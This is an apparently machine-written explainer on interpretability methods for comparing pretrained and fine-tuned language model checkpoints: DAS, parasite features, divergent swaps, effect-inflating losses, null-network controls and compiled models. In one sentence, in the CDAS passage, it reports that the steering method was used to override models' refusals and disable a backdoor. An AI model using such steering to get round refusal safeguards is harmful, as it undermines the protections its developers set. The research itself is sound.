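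The invented rule is harmless in practice because no researcher would propose it. Sutter and colleagues' second task uses a hypothesis that people have taken seriously, that a model adding two-digit numbers computes a carry digit. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but Mueller and colleagues could not find a carry variable in it that worked on random input pairs. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000. At layer 20, the flexible map passed the test that rotations had failed.

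But the same method could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten. The researchers retrained the map for every number from 1 to 9, and each time at least 96.6% of the swaps gave the chosen change. With 3 as the target, removing the carry changes the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 88, which no method of addition does. Because the map can impose nine wrong rules this easily, its success with ten is little evidence for the correct rule.

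The other checks support the same conclusion. Removing the map's two dimensions from the hidden state lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% ± 0.13 points, so the learned pair mattered slightly more than a random one but was clearly not essential. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal.

They also moved states to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded the resulting answers. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. These results do not rule out a real carry variable in Llama, which the model might store non-linearly.

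A third task shows that testing on new words does not expose a parasite feature. Llama read short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. The map learned to connect food with "negative" and entertainment with "positive". On words that were not in the training data, swapping between the two topics made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The distinction between food and entertainment is real, so it extends to new words even though its link to sentiment is false.

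Frozen transfer would catch a map that depended on accidental details of one checkpoint, but it could miss a parasite feature that combines two directions present in both checkpoints. If fine-tuning preserves those directions, the same false match could pass the test in both, and the experimenter would conclude that the carry algorithm had survived when neither checkpoint used the carry variable. This is also an inference, because Sutter and colleagues didn't compare a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning does preserve at least some directions, since Du and colleagues could exchange truthfulness directions between pretrained and tuned checkpoints, though not refusal directions.

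The opposite error is also possible. Suppose fine-tuning on stories about people widens the gender values in the two-coordinate example from −1 and +1 to −2 and +2. A rotation trained separately in each checkpoint would then fail in the pretrained one and succeed in the fine-tuned one. The experimenter would report that fine-tuning had taught the model to choose verbs by gender, when it had only made gender easier to distinguish.

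### Swapped states that no input produces

Swapping can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call this divergence and show that it is hard to avoid. Suppose the ordinary states of a class fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this problem for every swap.

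Three common methods produced divergent states in language models: adding the difference between two groups' average states, replacing states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and running Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price task. The earth mover's distance measures how far, on average, points in one set must travel to match those in another. By this measure, each method's altered states were further from ordinary states than a comparable set of ordinary states was.

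Some divergence is harmless. If later layers ignore a direction, an unusual value along it can't affect the answer. If they use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 1 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally but leads to the same output. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect a layer's total output can still alter the individual contributions that make it up.

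Divergence is harmful when it produces the expected output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. In one of their examples, a network decides by the sign of

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

On every ordinary input, h1 equals h2, so they cancel and the decision depends on h3 and h4. The recipient's state is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the source's is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Copying only h2 from the source produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. This makes h2 appear to carry the variable, but the decision changed only because the swap broke the cancellation. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. They also give an example in which an intervention activates a unit that is inactive on all ordinary inputs.

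The damage may also appear only in some contexts. In one constructed network, an altered state gives the expected answer until a separate context value passes 0.75, when the answer switches to a third class. With ordinary states, this switch requires a context value of at least 1. An experiment that used only low context values would miss the problem, and no experimenter can test every context.

According to Sutter and colleagues, parasite features are one form of harmful divergence, but they can be harder to notice than other forms. In the grammar example, the swap may move the state for "the man" to where the model normally represents a plural subject. A general test for unusual states could miss this because the new state is normal for other inputs.

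### A loss that keeps swaps closer to ordinary states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues adapted a loss that Grant had used with MAS. For each swap, they collect ordinary states from inputs that already have the variable values the swap should produce, and average them into a target, h_target. The loss penalises the swapped state for being far from the target or pointing in a different direction:

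L = ½ ‖h′ − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_target)

The training objective adds L, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual DAS loss. On Alpaca's price task, small weights reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. The dataset contained few inputs with exactly the right combination of values, so suitable ones had to be generated.

They also tried a version of the loss that applies only to the coordinates of the hypothesised variables, using it in place of the usual DAS loss. The test used a small network that sorted synthetic states into ten classes. Divergence along the two relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99% with either loss. The new loss also gave better results when they learned an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, runs with less divergence tended to have higher IIA on the new classes, and divergence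 accounted for 73% of the variation.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not guarantee that a swap uses the network's normal route. The loss also penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike, but it might still help against some parasite features. For the invented grammar rule, the target for a swap that makes the subject feminine would be an average of ordinary states for "the woman", and those states lead to "is". Pulling the swapped state towards that average should work against the false link, though Grant and colleagues did not test this prediction.

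They also did not compare checkpoints, but their results suggest how to do it. Fine-tuning can change which states are ordinary, so the experimenter should measure divergence in each checkpoint against that checkpoint's own states. Intervening on a frozen subspace might produce ordinary states in the pretrained checkpoint but unusual ones in the fine-tuned checkpoint. A failed transfer would then be weak evidence of a new algorithm. Copying a value between checkpoints is riskier, because the recipient's later layers have never received states from the other checkpoint.

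The loss gave better results on new classes, so it is reasonable to try it before a frozen transfer, although a transfer changes the weights and not the inputs.

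## How the training objective inflates a learned effect

The training loss also affects how far a swap moves the output. DAS often finds a direction that changes the output more than copying the entire hidden state does, even though the entire state includes whatever lies along that direction. On CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of 29 grammar tasks by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz traced most of this excess to the loss. An experimenter who compares DAS effects in two checkpoints may therefore be comparing what the loss added to each effect.

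### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ = h_source − h_recipient be the change in the state at a site. We can measure the output by z, the raw score of the source's answer minus that of the recipient's answer. The gradient w lists how much z rises per unit increase in each coordinate of the state. If z changes roughly in a straight line between the two states (the "first-order" approximation), copying the whole state changes z by w · Δ. Swapping along a single direction d of length 1 adds only (d · Δ)d to the state, so its effect is

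e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we divide the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only when the other effects add up to a negative number.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-coordinate example, the input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends on both, so w = (1, 1).

| What the swap copies | Change in the state | Effect on z |
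|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along (1, 0), where the variable lies | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along (0.92, 0.38), halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The part perpendicular to that direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect because it raises the second coordinate, which the input never changes. The perpendicular part lowers that coordinate by the same amount, so the two changes cancel when the whole state is copied. The direction that holds the variable exactly has an effect of 1, so the halfway direction's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the variable better.

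If the gradient is instead (0, 1), the output ignores the coordinate that varies. Copying the whole state then has no effect, but swapping along (0.71, 0.71) changes the state by (0.5, 0.5) and z by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this kind of false match.

For many input pairs, Tanyel and Ayvaz collect these quantities in a matrix,

M = average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

The average effect of a direction d is dᵀMd, which can take any value between M's smallest and largest eigenvalues. The effect of copying the whole state is the sum of the eigenvalues. In the example, M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and its eigenvalues, 1.207 and −0.207, sum to 1. The network and the inputs determine M, so the range of possible effects is known before any direction is trained. The loss determines where in that range the learned direction's effect falls. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked the first-order theory in Lean,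 a program that verifies proofs.

When all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect depends on a single angle θ, between the gradient and the average change in the state:

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The 45 degrees of the first example give 1.207. An angle of 60 degrees gives 1.5, and 75.5 degrees gives 2.5.

### Losses that keep falling as the effect grows

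Tanyel and Ayvaz call a loss effect-seeking if it keeps falling as the effect grows. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, behaves almost this way. Suppose a model assigns its answer a probability of 0.70 on the source input. If copying the whole state reproduces that probability, the loss is 0.36. A direction that raises the probability to 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.05, even though the model itself assigns only 0.70 on the source input. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), which looks for a subspace that encodes whether a sentence is metaphorical, trains DAS on the raw score of the original label minus that of the target label. This loss has no lower limit, so training can always reduce it by making the effect larger.

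A loss with a target effect is instead lowest when a swap produces that effect. One example is the squared difference between the swap's effect and the effect of copying the whole state. Other methods run no interventions and choose a direction from the hidden states alone, such as the difference between two classes' average states.

To see how much the loss matters, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS directions on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final state, the last layer's state at the last token. The answer depends on the input only through this state, so copying all of it has the same effect, which they call T, as replacing the entire input. Training started from the same three random directions for every loss.

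| Loss | Effect at the final state |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Median of 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at T | Median distance from T of 3.0% |

At least one direction exceeded T in 1,124 model-task combinations, and the direction learned with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them. Nearly all the exceptions came from tasks in which the recipient's answer was always "ever", a word to which the models assigned very low probability. Lowering its score further would increase z but hardly reduce cross-entropy, so the learned directions lowered it only a little.

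The excess was about the same after ten passes through the data as after one, so it is not a sign of unfinished training. It also persisted on new sentence templates. On name completion with two names, the effect learned with cross-entropy exceeded T in all 13 models tested. Another possible explanation is that the inputs differ in a second feature that partly cancels the first, which would make the whole-state effect too small. For instance, CausalGym's agreement tasks change both the noun and its number (singular or plural). When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the medians ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 times T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs.

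The angle formula was also accurate in thirteen of the models, where its prediction was typically within 2% to 6% of the largest effect a direct search could find. The fourteenth, Gemma-2 9B, compresses its final scores, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. In tasks with two possible answers, θ had a median of 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a ratio of 3.3. Larger subspaces didn't remove the excess. In these tasks, 64 dimensions gave about the same effect as one.

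### Sites inside the network

At earlier layers, other token positions carry part of the information, so the experimenter has to measure the whole-state effect at each site. One task pairs short film reviews: in the positive review, the writer thought the film was sweet and cherished it, and in the negative one, the writer thought it was vile and hated it. At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state had an effect of 0.09 T, while the DAS direction reached 0.86 T.

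Most of that difference came from changes in attention. Swapping along the learned direction made later layers attend more to the verb, but the ordinary change in the state did not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values in the recipient's run, 89% of the DAS effect disappeared.

They repeated the comparison at 18,221 sites in six small models. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 T. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. The median of these DAS effects was only 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T.

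Changing the loss to a squared error also helped here, provided the target was the site's own whole-state effect. The learned effect then ended close to that target. When the target was T, the learned effect still overshot the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09 T, because a single site normally supplies only part of T.

The same excess appears without any training. Summed over the sites, swapping along the average change in the state gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect, swapping along the average gradient gave 0.93 times, and swapping along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. The excess depends on which direction is swapped, and a loss that rewards larger effects steers training towards directions that produce it.

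The theory is less exact inside the network than at the final state. At 4,894 sites, at least one DAS run exceeded the largest effect the straight-line approximation allows, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the approximation because both effects are measured directly.

### What the CausalGym ranking measured

CausalGym ranks seven methods by how far their interventions move the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the methods' published scores by the benchmark's scores for whole-state patching. DAS had a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of nine model sizes, and no other method was consistently above 1.

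They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the recipient and the source, an error that affected the 19 tasks in which the two sentences can differ in length. They fixed it and reran those tasks on five models. The score for the difference between class averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and linear probes reached 96–100%. DAS still scored far higher, at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score.

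Whole-state patching scored about as well at the best DAS site in each layer as it did at its own best sites. DAS's lead therefore came from having a larger effect at equally good sites, not from finding sites where the network carries more of the information.

A map of DAS effects can also make information appear to stay at a word after the network has moved it elsewhere. In one task, a sentence that begins with "No farmer" can continue with "any", while one that begins with "The farmer" should continue with "some". In Pythia-1B, whole-state patching had its largest effect at the first word up to layer 3, then at "that", then at "has", and from layer 9 at the main verb. Between layers 6 and 8, DAS still gave effects of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the first word, where whole-state patching gave at most 0.06 T. If a fine-tuned checkpoint moved this information at an earlier or later layer, a DAS map might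 not show the change.

Some published effects above 100% are unreliable. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported that a sentiment direction had 109.8% of the whole-state effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran their code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, so the true effect could be below 100%.

### Why IIA can hide the excess

IIA measures only whether a swap produces the expected answer. Suppose the recipient's answer has a raw score 3 units higher than the source's, and copying the whole state puts the source's answer 3 units ahead. The effect is 6. A learned direction with an effect of 15 puts the source's answer 12 units ahead, but each swap counts as one success. If whole-state patching succeeds on every pair, IIA cannot show that the direction learned by DAS has a larger effect.

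The additional push can produce a success on pairs where whole-state patching fails. At the final state, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,103 combinations of model and task. Its IIA was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in 555 of these and significantly lower in 13. In another 317, both had an IIA of 100%, so IIA could not show the excess. At the sites inside the network where DAS had the larger effect, its median IIA was 33%, compared with 16% for whole-state patching.

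This is one reason a linear map's IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues observed. It also means IIA can be inflated in one checkpoint but not another. If whole-state patching already succeeds on every pair in the fine-tuned checkpoint but not in the pretrained one, an effect-seeking loss can raise IIA only in the pretrained one. The two will then look more alike than they are.

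A direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole hidden state and still be genuine. This was true of the direction in GPT-2 Small's hidden state that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine. The comparison measures how large an effect the network itself produces at the site, but not whether the direction holds the variable.

### Matching the source's probabilities

Another way to limit the effect is to train the swap to reproduce what the model does on the source input. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Concept DAS (CDAS), which keeps the swap from DAS but changes the loss. The new loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token after the swap with its probabilities on the source input. It is zero only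 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so if the answer has a probability of 0.70 on the source input, the loss penalizes a swap that pushes it to 0.95.

Bao and colleagues developed CDAS to steer models. They argue that training to maximise an answer's probability leads to overfitting and sometimes unnatural text. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, CDAS did not always beat methods trained on preferences between answers, though it may benefit more from larger models. They also used it to override refusals and disable a backdoor in a model's written reasoning, while preserving general usefulness.

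In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests at the final state, CDAS's median effect in each model was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T, much closer to T than cross-entropy's. Its effects on single tasks ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T. Inside the network, CDAS has the same weakness as a squared error aimed at T, because its target is the model's behaviour on the complete source input rather than what one site contributes. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites, but CDAS exceeded the effect of whole-state patching at 3,720 of these sites, and cross-entropy did so at 4,300.

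PSI, which trains a swap to reproduce the source's probabilities for a list of answers, has a similar target and might have the same problem. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models use parts of drug names as shortcuts, also trains DAS on probabilities over a few answer options. It found the strongest DAS effects in layers 7 to 10, close to layers 6 to 8, where activation patching had peaked. This agreement supports the location of the effects but doesn't show whether DAS made them too large.

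### Two checkpoints with different gradients

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured only pretrained checkpoints, so the implications for fine-tuning are inferred from their theory. Fine-tuning can change the gradient at a site, the change in the state, or both. Suppose it changes only the gradient, and Δ stays at (1, 0).

| Checkpoint | Gradient | Whole-state effect | Largest effect of one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
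| Pair 1, pretrained | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pair 1, fine-tuned | (1, 3.87) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Pair 2, pretrained | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Pair 2, fine-tuned | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

In pair 1, fine-tuning changes only the response to the second coordinate, which the input never changes. The angle grows from 60 to 75.5 degrees, and DAS trained separately in each checkpoint could give an effect two-thirds larger after fine-tuning. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had strengthened the variable. Freezing the direction doesn't solve the problem, because the best direction from the pretrained checkpoint has an effect of 1.5 there and 2.43 in the fine-tuned checkpoint.

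Pair 2 shows the opposite error. Only the fine-tuned checkpoint uses the coordinate that varies. Whole-state patching clearly shows this important change, but DAS could give an effect of 1 in both checkpoints.

One real pair of checkpoints has roughly the same geometry as pair 2. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 moral dilemmas from fiction. They wrote two versions of each dilemma, one sympathetic to the person involved and one condemning them, then measured how much the framing shifted the model's preference for "Yes" over "No".

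| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Angle between the framing and yes-or-no directions, layer 25 | About 87° | About 72° |
| Shift in the preference for "Yes" | +0.04 | +12.18 |

Both checkpoints contain the information, but only the tuned one uses it to reach a verdict. In the tuned model, copying the whole layer-20 state from the condemning version into the sympathetic one recovered 89% of the difference between the verdicts, and copying in the other direction recovered 52%.

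*Decoded but Unused* did not train DAS on either checkpoint. If we put its angles into the formula, the largest effect of one direction would be about twice the whole-state effect in the tuned checkpoint and more than ten times in the pretrained one. These ratios are rough because layer 25 is not the final state and small errors in an angle near 90 degrees change the ratio a lot. Still, DAS might well find a direction that changes the pretrained model's verdict, and an experimenter who relied on that result would miss the main effect of instruction tuning.

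At the final state, it is possible to check directly whether the gradient has changed. The model multiplies this state by a matrix, the readout, to get a raw score for each token. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, divide the change in a token's score between two checkpoints into three terms:

(h₂ − h₁) · w₁ + h₁ · (w₂ − w₁) + (h₂ − h₁) · (w₂ − w₁)

Here h is the final state after normalisation, w is the token's row in the readout, and the numbers mark the earlier and later checkpoints. If a single coordinate rises from 2 to 3 and its weight from 1 to 1.5, the score rises from 2 to 4.5. The change in the state accounts for 1 of that 2.5 increase, the change in the readout for 1, and the interaction between them for the remaining 0.5.

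He and colleagues also apply one checkpoint's readout to another's states. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B wrongly preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The same hidden state gave "are" when they applied the readout from the end of training. They studied stages of pretraining, but the swap would work equally well between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. If applying the fine-tuned readout to the pretrained states gives most of the improvement, a larger DAS effect after fine-tuning may reflect the readout rather than a new computation.

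### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a learned effect compare it with whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the whole-state effect, with a confidence interval. Because a site may work only together with another, also measure what it adds when another region of the sentence in the same layer is patched too, and keep the larger figure. The training pairs determine which region to use.
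2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the interval for this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the loss selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the learned swap with the later attention weights held fixed. The results of this check for the film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B are below, with effects as multiples of T.

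| Site | Whole-state effect | DAS effect | Ratio | DAS effect lost when attention is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | None | 88% |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0% |

The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair at each site and works for a direction found by any method. A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a direction, because the whole-state figure may include effects that the site produces jointly with another region.

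To compare two checkpoints, the experimenter should run the check in each and compare the whole-state effects before the learned ones. It is better to report these effects in raw score as well as in multiples of T, the shift that the framing produces, because T can change between checkpoints. In Gemma-3-4B, T rises from 0.04 to 12.18, and dividing by 0.04 would make even a small disturbance look very large.

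The reference also needs suitable pairs. In all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, the expected output is the source's own answer, but this is often not the case in tests of a high-level model. In the hierarchical-equality task with base (A, A, B, C) and source (A, B, C, C), swapping left equality should change the answer, but copying the whole state should not. The third step would therefore lead the experimenter to reject a correct direction. If the source is (A, D, B, C) instead, only left equality differs, so both interventions should give True. The experimenter can use pairs like this for the check and keep the others for distinguishing between rival algorithms.

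## Controls, known-answer tests and the verdict

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the standard analysis ran a huge number of statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Many methods find a plausible mechanism even in a network that cannot contain one. A high IIA in two checkpoints therefore means little until the experimenter knows what IIA the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find.

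### Testing against networks without the mechanism

The paper's remedy is to state a null hypothesis, meaning a specific way in which the result could arise without the mechanism, and to build networks for which that hypothesis is true. The experimenter runs the complete method on each of these B null networks and computes

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

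If none of 20 null networks reaches the real score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The null runs must include the whole search. An experimenter who tried 32 layers with three random starts each and kept the best of the 96 results has to do the same in all 20 null networks, which takes 1,920 runs.

The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than guessing would, but no layer's result differed significantly from that of the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another experiment, the null networks kept Pythia-160M's word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and had random weights everywhere else. Probes for the locations of places explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone, and still explained 38% after the last random layer. Guessing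 is therefore too easy a baseline for information that the words themselves supply.

These experiments tested probes, but the same argument applies to swaps. Researchers typically report IIA as a single number with no measure of uncertainty, even though it comes from a limited sample of pairs and often from a random search for the map.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What it can rule out | How to read it |
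|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The map or the word embeddings produce the match without any learned computation | Each checkpoint should beat its random versions |
| Shuffled labels | The map memorises pairs, or training material has leaked into the test | IIA on held-out pairs should fall to the guessing score |
| Arbitrary labels | The map can attach any answer to a distinction in the hidden state | The score should be far below the score on the real task |
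| Random subspace of equal rank | Copying that many coordinates changes the answer whichever ones they are | Learned and transferred subspaces should both beat it |
| Several training seeds | The result depends on one lucky start | Gaps between checkpoints should exceed gaps between seeds before they count as change |
| Whole-state patching at the same site | The training loss supplies the effect, not the network | A learned effect without a whole-state effect is not evidence about the site |
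| Unseen templates | The map depends on particular wording | IIA should hold up in both checkpoints |

A model with random weights is an easy control for a language model to pass. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps failed even this test, but a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version will usually both pass it, and passing doesn't show whether they share a variable. An early pretraining checkpoint that can't yet do the task is a more demanding control, because it already contains ordinary word statistics.

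The two label controls test different things. Shuffling the expected outputs among the training pairs leaves no rule to learn, whereas arbitrary labels replace the real rule with a consistent but meaningless one that a flexible method can learn and apply to new pairs.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) shows how much this second control can matter. In one task, the subject's gender decides whether a sentence continues with "he" or "she". The control task keeps the same two groups of sentences but replaces the answers with "dog" and "give". Arora and colleagues measured how far a swap moves the log odds from the recipient's answer toward the source's, then subtracted the same measurement on the control task to get a selectivity score. For both scores, they took the best token position in each layer and averaged over layers and all 29 tasks.

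| One-dimensional method | Effect, Pythia-410M | Selectivity | Effect, Pythia-6.9B | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the larger model, DAS had almost three times the effect of a probe but was less selective. Probe training doesn't use the model's output, so a probe learns the same direction for both tasks, while DAS trains on the output and can learn a new direction that promotes "dog" and "give". The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because its swaps sometimes moved the arbitrary words slightly the wrong way. These published scores predate Tanyel and Ayvaz's correction of the position error in the code, so the scores for methods other than DAS are probably too low.

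Low selectivity doesn't prove that a direction is false, because DAS can attach "dog" and "give" to a real distinction the model makes between masculine and feminine subjects. But when the control score is high, the score on the real task can't by itself establish a link between gender and the pronoun. Both checkpoints need the control, since fine-tuning may make the distinction sharper. If the DAS effect rose from 5 to 8 while the control effect rose from 1 to 4, selectivity would stay at 4, and the larger DAS effect wouldn't be evidence that fine-tuning had strengthened the variable.

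The near-zero scores for a random direction apply only to one dimension. On average, a random subspace with k of a state's d dimensions carries a fraction k/d of the difference between two states. In a state with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 10% for a subspace of 400 and half for one of 2,048. If the recipient and source runs are equally confident, an answer flips roughly when the swap moves the state halfway to the source, so swapping a random half of the state could flip many answers. A subspace as large as those Dalton found for the carry digit would need to flip more answers than a random subspace of the same size.

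Repeating DAS with several random seeds measures how reliable the search is, and the experimenter should report every run, not just the best. Any general claim about what fine-tuning on arithmetic does to a model also requires repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds, because a single fine-tuned checkpoint shows only what happened in one run.

Testing on new examples isn't enough if they come from the same template as the training examples. Arora and colleagues, for instance, trained on 400 pairs per task and tested on 100 others from the same template. Even new wording doesn't rule out some false matches, such as the link between food and negative reviews that Sutter and colleagues carried over to unseen words.

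### Fine-tuning a model whose algorithm is known

Controls measure what a procedure finds when there is no mechanism. Testing whether the procedure can tell a preserved algorithm from a changed one also requires checkpoints for which the answer is already known. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into transformer weights, so researchers can try their methods on a model they fully understand. Compiled models are less realistic than trained ones, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

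Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, compiled a three-block transformer that counts the a's in a string of letters, then fine-tuned it to count the b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, so the model could keep counting a's and add that amount. They call such a small addition to an existing mechanism a wrapper.

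| Fine-tuning data (learning rate 0.01) | Correct on strings with the fixed difference | Correct on strings without it |
|---|---|---|
| No strings with the fixed difference | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Only strings with the fixed difference | 98.3% | 0.2% |

Both models appear to count b's when every test string has the fixed difference. The attention maps show that the second model still attends to the a's and almost ignores the b's, which suggests why it fails on other strings. In a model fine-tuned on strings with the fixed difference, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%.

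The learning rate also mattered. A second compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting in its first block and reading off the answer in its third. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find the letter at another rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the model kept the sorting step, changed the reading step and answered 91.1% of ordinary test strings correctly. At 0.1, fine-tuning distorted the sorting step, but the model answered 99.3% correctly. On strings with a fixed relation between the letters at the old and new ranks, which neither model had seen in fine-tuning, the model trained at 0.0001 scored 82.6% and the one trained at 0.1 scored 34.5%. The model trained at 0.1 had apparently lost the original algorithm, despite its higher score on the ordinary test.

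They found wrappers in trained networks too. In small transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons could restore the original counting behaviour. They also fine-tuned story-writing models with 91 million parameters to avoid plot twists, then trained them on twists again. Two of these models included twists in 12% of their stories before this retraining, and in 69% and 81% after 300 steps. A comparison model whose pretraining data contained no twists also started at 12% but reached only 44%.

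Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of them. The evidence for wrappers is good where a spurious shortcut was available. Quick relearning of a lost capability is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because it shows that the weights kept something useful but not that the fine-tuned model still uses it. They knew only the original model's mechanism by construction, and inferred the fine-tuned model's mechanism from attention maps, probes, pruning and retraining.

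They did not run interchange interventions, which could test for the wrapper directly. Suppose the fixed difference is 1 and the recipient has 3 a's and 4 b's. If the source has 6 a's and 7 b's, swapping in its count gives 7 whether the model counts a's and adds 1 (the wrapper) or counts b's. If the source has 6 a's and 2 b's, the swap gives 7 if the model uses the wrapper and 2 if it counts b's.

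Compiled models also make it possible to build a pair of checkpoints for each verdict that a comparison might reach:

| How to build the second checkpoint from the first | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Add a little random noise to the weights | Same variable, same code |
| Rotate the hidden states throughout, and adjust the weights to compensate | Same variable, new code |
| Train it with swaps until it holds the variables of another algorithm for the same task | Different algorithm |

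Jain and colleagues added such noise before fine-tuning and lost no accuracy. The rotation doesn't change any outputs, because compiled models have no normalisation layers. For the last pair, the experimenter can train with swaps, as Sutter and colleagues did for the three-pair task. A procedure that misjudges any of these pairs is not ready for a language model, though one that judges them all correctly may still fail on a harder case.

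### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva created known answers on a larger scale, with the six hundred networks that sort or count. Their method, Congruity, works on the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other:

1. In each model, find components that can be altered without changing its answers on the task.
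2. Alter them to produce variants of the model, which should all run the same algorithm as the original.
3. Take two variants of model A and one of model B, and check which are more alike. Similarity here means how well a linear map predicts one network's hidden states from the other's, in both directions.
4. Do the same with two variants of B and one of A, and repeat with new variants.

If p_A is the share of rounds in which the two A variants are closer to each other, and p_B is the same for B, then

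congruity = 1 − |p_A + p_B − 1|

When the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, every comparison is equally likely to go either way, so both shares are 0.5 and congruity is 1. If a variant is always closer to its own set than to the other, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0. Shares of 0.9 give a congruity of 0.2.

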